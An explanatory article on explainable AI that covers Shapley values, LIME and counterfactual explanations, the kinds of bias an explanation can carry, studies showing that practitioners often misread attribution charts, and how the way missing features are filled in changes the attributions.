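# How people use explanations of machine-learning models in decisions, and when biased explanations mislead them

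## What is a model explanation, and how can one be biased?

In machine learning, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a certain output, for a person who may act on it. The model is a function that a computer has learned from past cases. A bank's credit model, for example, takes in facts about an applicant, called features, such as income, debts and payment record, and returns a risk score. Many modern models combine so many features in such complex ways that even their builders cannot follow the calculation. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to explain the outputs of such models. Explanations can be global, describing how a model behaves overall, or local, describing why it gave one output, such as one applicant's score. Loan officers and rejected applicants usually see local explanations.

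People call an explanation biased when it misleads in a consistent direction, but the term "biased explanation" covers several different faults. The explanation may accurately describe an unfair model. The explanation method may skew its results. Someone may have presented only the favorable facts, or the reader may have drawn a wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation. Telling these faults apart takes some knowledge of what explanations contain and how software produces them.

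### Models people can read, and models they cannot

Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from only age and number of past crimes. Anyone can work through the rules by hand, and they are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 inputs.

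When a model is too complicated to understand, or its owner keeps it secret, people usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which is a second calculation, made after training, that approximates what the model does. Rudin objects that the approximation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If an explanation matches the model's output 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader does not know which. An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs while using different features. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation based on race could match most of the predictions even though the model doesn't use race as an input. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this error when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS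 scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

Rudin therefore recommends using readable models for high-stakes decisions. A readable model does not need an approximate explanation, but people can still misread it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model has to correct for age, so it gives age a weight. A doctor who sees that weight could wrongly conclude that older patients have the disease more often.

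### Four forms of explanation

The most common post-hoc explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

A saliency map is an attribution that highlights parts of an image or text. For example, a heat map over a photograph of a dog might highlight the dog's face. The highlighting shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map of evidence for "transverse flute".

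Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 does not get a loan but would have got it with £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though Wachter and colleagues add that several different counterfactuals are often more useful than only the one with the smallest change, because a person can alter some facts and not others.

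A written rationale gives reasons in sentences, such as "flagged because the amount is unusual for this customer and the device is new". Sometimes it is translated from an attribution. For example, the fraud-review screen in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) has a risk score, a bar chart of attributions and short "reason codes" that software derives from the same numbers. A language model can also write a rationale without deriving it from an attribution.

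### How the Shapley value divides a score

The best-known way to compute attributions comes from cooperative game theory. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) asks how a landlord with a cornfield and a group of landless peasants should divide a crop that neither side can produce alone. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. For a model, the features take the place of the players and the output that of the crop.

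A risk score might give 40 points for high debt, 20 for late payments and 20 more for having both. An applicant with neither problem scores 0, and an applicant with both scores 80. Debt accounts for 40 of those 80 points if it is counted first and 60 if late payments are counted first, because the extra 20 points go to whichever feature is counted second.

| Order | Points for debt | Points for late payments |
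|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 40 | 40 |
| Late payments first | 60 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 30 |

The extra 20 points belong to the combination, and the averaging splits them evenly. In general, for a model with *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the features in *S*, and no others, come before *i*. With two features, each fraction is one half, so debt gets ½(40 − 0) + ½(80 − 20) = 50.

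The number of groups of features doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at 30 features, so software estimates the values. The most familiar example is SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced. A trained model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases, called the background distribution. Choosing different cases can change the attributions.

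Real attributions normally start from an average prediction rather than from zero. In Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, a model prices a flat at €300,000, which is €10,000 below the average prediction of €310,000. A nearby park adds €30,000, the floor area adds €10,000, the storey adds nothing and a ban on cats subtracts €50,000, which adds up to the €10,000 shortfall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The values must sum to the output being explained, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same. This is an advantage over more improvised methods, but *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) points out that practitioners can find the original formula unclear, and that researchers tend to rely on such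 axioms regardless of the application. A fair division of credit may not be what the reader wants to know. In the example above, debt gets 50 points, but paying it off lowers the score by 60, from 80 to 20. Late payments get 30 points, but clearing them lowers the score by 40. Molnar's chapter warns against using Shapley values to predict such changes. An applicant who wants to know what would change the outcome needs a counterfactual.

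### How LIME reaches its numbers

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a model's output for a single case. LIME makes many copies of the case, each with some randomly chosen features switched off, and records the complex model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum of a few features to these outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The features' weights in this sum are the explanation. The method relies on the model being roughly linear near the case, just as a curved surface looks roughly flat from close up. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is not roughly linear even there, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind.

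The toy risk score allows only four copies: both problems (80), debt alone (40), late payments alone (20) and neither (0). If each copy appears once and its weight halves for each problem switched off, LIME's best fit gives debt about 53 points and late payments about 33. The Shapley values were 50 and 30. Both results are calculated correctly. They differ because the score adds extra points when both problems occur together, which a plain sum of two numbers cannot reproduce, and the two methods handle those extra points differently. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular weighting makes LIME's regression return the Shapley values exactly, but LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb.

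### Four faults that look alike

Now suppose the bank turns an applicant down, attaches an explanation, and somebody ends up with a false belief or an unfair result.

A model can be biased even when its explanation is faithful. Suppose the model adds risk points for living in a district where most residents belong to one ethnic minority, and the attribution correctly shows a large contribution from the postcode. Detecting such problems is one of the main reasons to have explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers and had no bearing on religion. The remedy in such a case is to repair the data or the model, since changing the explanation method would only make the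 defect easier or harder to see.

Method bias is a systematic skew in the explanation method. Suppose the bank's model also reads a letter from the applicant, and the highlighting always falls on the opening words. The loan officer would conclude that the greeting mattered. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this bias by training language models on random strings of full stops and commas with random labels. The models had nothing to learn and performed at chance, so a neutral method should have ranked each of the 20 positions first about equally often. On one of the models, the simplest gradient-based method strongly favoured the start of the string, while a more elaborate one was less skewed by position but tended to rank full stops above commas. Kamp and colleagues are cautious about the cause because the type of model and the random seed used in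 training also change the pattern.

Explanations can also be biased by social group. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods on five language models, mostly using pairs of sentences that differed only in their gendered words. The explanations differed significantly by gender in how faithful, stable and simple they were, even when the models had been trained only on an unbiased dataset. Retraining the lender's model on fairer data therefore might not remove such a gap. The lender has to test the explanation method on cases with a known answer, and replace it if it fails.

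These two faults can be hard to distinguish from the outside. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group, such as race or gender. Both get the loan, but one applicant's explanation puts a heavier penalty on debt, while the other's gives more credit for income. Popoola and Sheppard treat this as a model that applies different criteria to different groups, which a comparison of approval rates would miss. But an explanation method that works less well for one group could produce the same pair of explanations from a model that applies the same criteria to both. One way to find out is to query the model directly, changing only the debt for each applicant and comparing how far the two scores move.

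A selective explanation can mislead by omission even though everything in it is true. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that tells a rejected woman she would have been approved if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for a much smaller loan. This is true, but the model would also have approved her if she were a man, and the bank deliberately withholds that. Checking the explanation's faithfulness to the model won't reveal the omission, because each statement is accurate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says such selection is possible because one output usually has several possible explanations, which matters most when the explainer and the recipient have different interests. It helps to have rules about who chooses the explanation and what it must include, or to give someone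 access to ask the model other questions.

Reader bias can occur even when the model and the explanation are both sound. Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Attributions address the first question. A model may use a proxy, such as time at the current address, that predicts repayment without causing it, and an applicant who reads the attribution as an answer to the second question will learn something false about lending. Experts can be biased readers too. In another of the paper's examples, a credit officer who believes that only income matters receives a chart of 20 features, cannot make sense of it, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. A plainer format or some training might help that officer, but more exact numbers would not. To find out whether a change helped, the bank would have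 to ask its readers what they concluded.

### Who asks, and what they want to know

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by a model. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) divides stakeholders into five classes: developers, deployers, users, regulators and affected parties. In an organisation, these are roughly the engineers, managers, expert decision-makers, auditors and people whom the decisions are about.

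Engineers want to know what the model relies on and what they should fix. Managers ask whether it is fit for use, for example whether it can inform employees' decisions and whether it will cut costs (*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2023). Experts who handle individual cases, such as doctors and fraud analysts, need to decide whether to follow a particular output. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) adds that they may also have to justify what they did. Their needs change over time. In an example from *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a doctor wants an overview of a risk model when starting to use it, and later wants the reasons for one patient's score. Auditors, including regulators, want to know whether the model treats people fairly and lawfully, and whether anyone can show that it does.

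People affected by a decision want something different from an explanation. Wachter and colleagues write that it should help them understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what would bring a better result next time. *Information That Matters* (2024) collects questions from people with little knowledge of AI into a question bank, so that designers can start from those questions rather than from whatever the software computes.

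One explanation will rarely serve all five. A Shapley chart can help an engineer find a faulty input, but Martens and colleagues use such a chart as an example of an incoherent explanation when a lay applicant receives it as the reason for a refusal. The interests of these groups also differ. If a bank tells an applicant that an income above 3,000 dollars would have secured the loan, the applicant knows what to aim for, but the bank has revealed the threshold in its lending rule.

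## Who uses explanations at work, and how closely do they read them?

Inside organisations, the engineers who build the models read explanations most. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and they described what they would want from explanations. The finding about engineers comes from the other thirty or so, who worked at about twenty companies, universities and non-profits. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field, so they were probably more interested in explanations than most employers are.

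Bhatt and colleagues describe eight deployments as examples. In five, engineers read the explanations, for models with tasks such as detecting smiles and distributing cash. In the other three, the readers were loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. No borrower or policyholder saw the explanation in any of the eight. Engineers mostly wanted to check before deployment that the features that matter most to the model made sense. Some executives wanted explanations because the company's AI principles called for them, and in some cases this became a formality.

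The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Organisations judged explanations against the views of domain experts, and the software's explanations often disagreed with those views, partly because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis. Engineers can investigate an odd explanation in a way that customers can't. Some methods were also too slow to run while a customer waited, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and an explanation could leak private information from the model.

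Even when the readers were experts (loan officers, risk analysts and moderators), the organisations judged explanations on a technical criterion, whether the features' contributions add up to the model's output. Exact Shapley values always meet it, so meeting it is no evidence that a loan officer can read the chart.

Later research suggests that the gap remains, though it does not measure change directly. Umm-e-Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Seven of the 14 named end users as the audience for their explanations, a group that for some included business teams and regulators. Five of those seven had no standard way of explaining models to them. Data scientists could use SHAP or LIME for technical and legal colleagues. Ten of the 14 complained that it was difficult to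 communicate with non-technical people, and one, who built models for real estate, called the knowledge gap "the biggest gripe in the industry". People at these companies intended to explain models to outsiders, which four interviewees said law or regulation required, but they mostly improvised how they did it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. Over that period, practitioners became more aware of responsible AI, companies made the work more routine, and toolkits and guidelines spread. Practitioners have also begun to involve end users and domain experts, though with considerable friction. They still get little training and uneven support from employers, and few tools fit their daily work. The review covers fairness, privacy and safety as well as explanations, so it cannot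 show how the use of explanations in particular has changed.

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of what researchers know about practice therefore comes from practitioners' own accounts.

### How practitioners choose a method and check it

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and asked each about a recent project. Feature attribution was by far the most common type (24 people), but respondents named 16 different techniques within it. Their usual aims were to understand patterns in data, increase trust and debug models. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. The table gives their answers about choosing and checking a method, where they could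 often pick more than one.

| Answer | Share | People (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| *Why they chose the method* | | |
| Easy to implement, or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
| Popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% | 10 |
| *How they evaluated the explanations* | | |
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks | 38.2% | 13 |
| Used quantitative metrics | 35.3% | 12 |
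| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% | 8 |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% | 4 |
| *What they found difficult* | | |
| Knowing how to check quality | 44.1% | 15 |
| Explaining results to end users | 44.1% | 15 |
| Fitting explanations into the workflow | 38.2% | 13 |

The sample has only 34 people, so each one accounts for about three percentage points, and the respondents chose to take part. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful may have been keener to answer. The figures therefore can't be generalized to the industry. But people with an active interest in explanations are the most likely to check them, and eight of the 34 had either not tested whether the explanation described the model accurately or had assumed that it did.

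Explanation methods can disagree about the same output, so it matters when people choose one because it is easy or popular. The research literature gives practitioners little help in choosing. Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and 11% included a study with users.

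The most common check in the table, comparison with expert knowledge, tests the model and the explanation together. Suppose a hospital's model has learned something false about asthma. A doctor will think a faithful explanation of that model is wrong, but will see no problem with an unfaithful one that lists the textbook risk factors. When the comparison fails, somebody still has to find out whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

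Even so, most respondents were satisfied. Fifteen said explanations had helped them significantly, and eleven said moderately. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because people can be enthusiastic about charts they have misread.

### What data scientists miss

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools. They first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their everyday work, then built those problems into the task. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant received a working notebook with the data and the model, a printed tutorial, and one of two tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve for each feature, so a person can read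 each curve separately.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal workers into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
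| Arbitrary grouping | Sorted weekly working hours into bands of 30 | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work well today | 10 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 |

The average participant noticed about two and a half of the six problems. Nearly everyone doubted that a model from 1994 would suit the present, and most saw that 20 errors were too few to draw conclusions from, but a person can reach both conclusions without reading a chart closely. The four faults in the data were a better test of reading. The 11 participants noticed these faults in 11 of 44 possible cases, even though the researchers asked directly about each affected feature and counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further as noticing.

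The change to the ages caused a visible spike in predicted income at exactly 38. One participant saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the test used the same altered data as the model, so the agreement was not evidence that the data were sound. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

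Some participants trusted a tool because of its reputation, even when they did not fully understand it. One admitted to not fully grasping SHAP values, but reasoned that the tool was popular and that its makers must have had a reason for showing them. Another took the tool's public availability as a sign that it "must be doing something right". Respondents in the 2026 survey likewise chose their methods for ease and popularity. Two participants, by contrast, gave up on their tool. One of them had noticed that the charts used different scales. Many others missed this and so misjudged how much each feature contributed.

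Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real charts. For the rest, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa. If people were paying attention to what the charts showed, the second group should have objected.

People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content made some difference. But they were just as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Few people in any group said they were suspicious. Overall, about two thirds thought the model was more ready than not, 14% were neutral and 18% gave it a low rating.

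The written answers show how respondents reached their conclusions. One respondent, looking at a rearranged chart, put together a story about an educated, married, white private-sector worker and decided that a high income "makes actual sense". Another, looking at a genuine chart, approved of the model's higher income predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Someone who knows the subject can produce a story like this for almost any list of features, so a plausible story is a poor test of a chart.

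Most respondents did not know what the charts measured. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the score in a single-case explanation meant, and fewer than 2% could do so for charts of a single feature or of the whole model. About half did not understand the charts at all, and often mistook the score for the model's prediction. People who used the GAM read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and reported less mental effort.

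People with more years in machine learning were somewhat better at reading the charts and less willing to deploy the model. But one respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, and another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in a rearranged chart.

The survey respondents received a $20 gift card, were not deciding on a real launch, and could not explore the data themselves. They might have taken more care, or had less time, if a customer had been waiting. But most of the 11 people the researchers observed also missed the faults, even though they could run any test they liked.

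### Why a ready-made chart can leave people knowing less

One possible reason is that a chart lets people stop investigating too early. Bounded rationality is the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested whether explanation tools encourage this. They gave 119 practitioners the same census data, again with the altered ages and the doubled education feature, and asked them five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

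Some of the wrong answers would attract a hasty reader. One question showed a chart of one person's attributions, with the prediction cut off, and asked what the model had predicted. The right answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. A reader who noticed only the large negative bar for the model's starting value, or who stopped at "never married", would say low income.

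| What participants had | Time on the questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 min | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 3.9 min | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 min | 42% | 3.5 |
| Interactive dashboard (Microsoft) | 3.3 min | 41% | 4.5 |
| Interactive What-If Tool (Google) | 4.6 min | 42% | 4.7 |

The group without ready-made explanations took at least four times as long and was the most accurate. Its members could open hints that contained charts or code, follow a link to an explanation package, or write something themselves, and they wrote code and read documentation far more than the other groups. So the experiment compares people who were given a chart with people who had to find or make one. They must have spent some of the 20 minutes programming, so time is only a rough measure of attention. The difference in accuracy is harder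 to attribute to programming.

Participants who used the interactive tools found them laborious. They spent no longer on the questions and did no better than those with static charts, though Kaur and colleagues had expected the tools to make people think more carefully. One participant said that getting any insight from the What-If Tool felt like too much of a burden.

The 2020 and 2024 studies differ on the role of experience. In the 2024 study, more experienced practitioners were just as likely as others to settle for a merely plausible answer, though slightly less likely to pick the answer suggested by a glance at the chart. People who were less sure of their answers and more willing to believe that the data contained errors tended to answer more questions correctly. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, so they do not show that making people more doubtful would make them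 more accurate.

### The appeal of a single ranking

When developers read explanations quickly, they are often looking at one chart, which ranks features by overall importance. SHAP explains one output at a time, so to summarise a whole model, the software averages the size of each feature's contribution across all training cases, ignoring its sign. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers in 2020 about how they used explanation tools. All ten used this ranking, though the interviewers had not asked about it in particular. They used it to see what a model had learned, check that the top features matched their expectations, decide what to examine next, and tell colleagues about the model.

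This seems to conflict with Bhatt and colleagues, whose interviewees reported no deployed explanations of whole models. The two groups of researchers were probably counting different things. The ranking is a by-product of single-case explanations, and a developer can consult it every day even if no one has deployed it.

Ranking features by their average contribution can hide large effects on a few applicants. If one feature adds 50 points to the scores of one in ten applicants and nothing to the rest, and another adds 5 points to every score, both contribute 5 points on average and would rank equally. An analyst checking for unfair treatment would want to know about the first feature, particularly if the applicants it affects have something in common.

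The same thing happens in real data. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on the census data. Ranked by average contribution, the usual measure, capital gains were the third most important feature, but they were among the top three contributions for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much smaller average contribution but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average, but a few extreme cases put them second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest contribution.

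Seven of the ten developers came back for a second session. They first described a model using the usual ranking of features, and most concentrated on the top three to five. Then they saw three more rankings beside it: by range, by range without the extreme cases, and by how often a feature was among the top three. They became less sure of their descriptions, and one could no longer tell which chart to trust. Five of the seven said disagreements between the rankings were a good place to look for insights or faults. One developer found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly realistic and suggested missing or mistyped values.

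The notebooks had contained the relevant details from the start, in plots showing every case, but the developers had not drawn the lesson from them. One said the extra rankings gave similar information in a form that was much easier to read.

The participants' main objection to the extra charts was that they took time. The developer who had become unsure which chart to trust resolved to be more vigilant in future, but added that people in industry are often "strapped for time" and that it would be easy to skip the extra charts. The participants had used them for less than an hour, so they may have overestimated the time needed. All seven also saw the single ranking first, so some of their new doubts may have come simply from looking a second time. But they already knew that the average had weaknesses, and one called such rankings a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things". They had kept using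 the average because it was fast.

### Reading with beliefs already in place

People who read an explanation carefully bring their own ideas about what should matter. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which profession an online biography described. Each participant saw a model's prediction, sometimes with a LIME explanation and sometimes with two similar past cases. Most participants were educated and had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them more attentive than usual.

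How closely participants read the explanations depended on what they already thought about the answer. One participant overruled the model because they knew that some truck drivers earn good money. Others who felt sure of their answer sometimes decided without checking the explanation when the model agreed with them. Participants with no firm view examined the explanations most closely, though they were the least able to judge whether the reasons were good. If they found nothing implausible, they tended to accept the prediction.

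When participants did examine an attribution, they compared it with the weights they would have chosen. One agreed that age was important but was "surprised by the magnitude". Another thought age should have counted for more than education. Such comparisons can expose a bad model, and some participants rightly became wary when an explanation gave gender a large weight. But a few people rejected a correct prediction, one they had earlier made themselves, mainly because they disliked some detail of the explanation.

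Readers also adjusted their beliefs to fit what the model showed them. One participant saw the prediction "professor" next to highlighted medical words, decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted both the prediction and the explanation. That inference may be sensible, but the data scientists in the 2020 study rationalized the spike at 38 in the same way, and readers cannot tell from their own reasoning whether they are making a sensible inference or rationalizing.

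Highlighting changed how people read the text. One participant said the coloured words made them "think less", and another scanned the pink and blue words instead of reading the biography. Chen and colleagues found that the similar cases interfered less, because people could look at the person in question first and the examples afterwards. These observations don't establish whether either format leads to better decisions.

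Beliefs affect even the simplest part of reading an explanation, which is seeing how strongly a word is highlighted. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences each, with the words shaded in different strengths of red. The workers rated how important one of the words had been to the model, from 1 to 7, which the strength of its shade indicated. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so nothing else about a word could predict its shade.

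The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people broadly read the explanation as intended. But with the colour held constant, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings too, which suggests that people were partly reporting what they would have found important in a review. One participant saw a full stop shaded red, could not think why it should matter, and gave it a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color".

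This participant was discarding the kind of information that explanations are supposed to provide. The header words that revealed the fault in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier also looked irrelevant, and a reader who discounts such words will miss the fault.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the test with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 English-language participants and attributions from a real model. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, while other influences, such as sentence length, appeared in only some. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, since every word gets a bar of the same width, but left most of the other distortions in place. Adjusting the colours to compensate corrected one distortion, a drift in the ratings during the session, but introduced a new one for word length.

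The readers were laypeople looking at single words, and the study does not show how much such errors would change anyone's decision. The errors are still reader bias, because they arose when people read the displayed numbers.

### When a quick look is enough

A quick look is reasonable when the chart serves only to suggest what to examine next, as in early debugging. A developer who sees capital losses near the top of one ranking and far down another can open the data and find the extreme values within minutes. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer has lost little, and later tests may still catch a fault missed at this stage.

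When a reviewer looks at a model's explanations and finds nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that the model is sound. In the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, participants noticed faults planted in the data about a quarter of the time. Suppose that 100 out of 200 models have such a fault, and that a reviewer catches one faulty model in four and never raises a false alarm. The reviewer stops 25 models and passes 175, of which 75 are faulty. The chance that a model is faulty falls from 50% before the review to 43% once it has passed. The one-in-four rate is only a rough estimate, because it comes from 11 people and four faults, but a reviewer would have to catch far more faults before a clean result could justify a launch.

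How closely people read an explanation matters most when it is the last check on a model. Data scientists at financial firms told Bhatt and colleagues that they saw explanations as a way to show that a model is sound, and that internal risk and legal teams must review their models. A reviewer needs to know what the numbers on the explanation's chart measure and to test the model on cases chosen to expose a fault. Writing down beforehand what a sound model should look like also helps. A participant observed by Kaur and colleagues said that it is hard to evaluate what a tool shows without a hypothesis.

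A quick look at an explanation also cannot show whether a model is fair. One survey respondent looked at a ranking of features and concluded that ethnicity and gender had little influence on the model. But a low rank means only that a feature contributes little on average. The feature could still decide the outcome for a small group, and other features could act as proxies for it. Other respondents expected the tools to check automatically for social bias in the data or for unfair outcomes, which no such tool could do at the time.

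Loan officers and content moderators have less opportunity to check an explanation. They can't retrain the model or search its training data, and they may have only a few minutes for each case. The studies of how closely people read explanations observed data scientists, other people with technical training and online workers. They did not measure how carefully loan officers read the same charts at work.

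## How reliable are feature attributions?

A reader who understands an attribution chart can still draw a false conclusion from it if the numbers measure something other than what the reader wants to know. What they measure depends partly on what the software substitutes for an absent feature, and more than one substitute is defensible.

### Two correct attributions for one customer

Suppose a bank sends a reminder letter to every customer who pays late and to nobody else. Its data then contain two yes/no features, "late payment" and "reminder letter", which always agree. Half of the customers have "yes" for both. A risk model uses only "late payment" and returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its average output is 0.5. For a customer with "yes" for both, the output is 1, and a Shapley attribution has to divide the extra 0.5 between the two features.

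To do this, the software needs the model's average output when only one of the features is known. It can draw values for the missing feature from all customers (independently) or only from customers who match on the known feature (conditionally).

| What the software knows | Average output, independent drawing | Average output, conditional drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late payment: yes | 1 | 1 |
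| Reminder letter: yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to late payment** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Attribution to reminder letter** | **0** | **0.25** |

The averages differ only when the letter is the only known feature. Independent drawing then takes the late-payment value from all customers, and half the draws are "yes". Conditional drawing takes it only from customers who got a letter, and every draw is "yes". With independent drawing, the late payment therefore adds 0.5 in either order and the letter adds nothing. With conditional drawing, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders.

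When a model never uses a feature that perfectly predicts its output, drawing missing values conditionally on the known features gives that feature credit, while drawing them independently gives it zero. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same arithmetic to show how much attributions depend on this choice.

Both results are Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet certain conditions. This determines how to divide the credit once the averages in the table are fixed, but there are many ways to compute the averages. One model can therefore have many different Shapley values, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. The condition that an irrelevant feature gets zero does not rule out the result from conditional drawing, where the letter is relevant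 because knowing about it changes the average output.

### True to the model or true to the data

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this choice as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Independent drawing is true to the model because it credits only features the model's calculation uses, whereas conditional drawing is true to the data because it credits a feature for the information it carries about the output, given how features occur together in the population.

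Janzing and colleagues argue for independent drawing. They distinguish a customer's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. If an analyst changes the letter field from "yes" to "no" and leaves the late payment alone, the output stays at 1, so the letter is not a cause and should get an attribution of zero. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional drawing and used independent drawing only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right quantity, and they warn other researchers against "improving" SHAP by replacing it.

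*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues against independent drawing because it shows only direct effects. The paper objects that this ignores root causes, such as a genetic marker, that act through other features, and that people do not usually assign causes that way. If the bank's model read only the letter, independent drawing would give the late payment an attribution of zero, even though the late payment caused the letter. The paper proposes building the causal relations between features into the calculation, which requires knowing them.

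Which version is better depends on the question. An engineer who wants to remove unused inputs needs independent drawing, since conditional drawing could make the letter look indispensable. Someone who wants to know what kind of customer gets a high score may prefer conditional drawing. Independent drawing is a problem for an auditor because it gives a protected characteristic zero attribution if the model uses a perfect stand-in for it.

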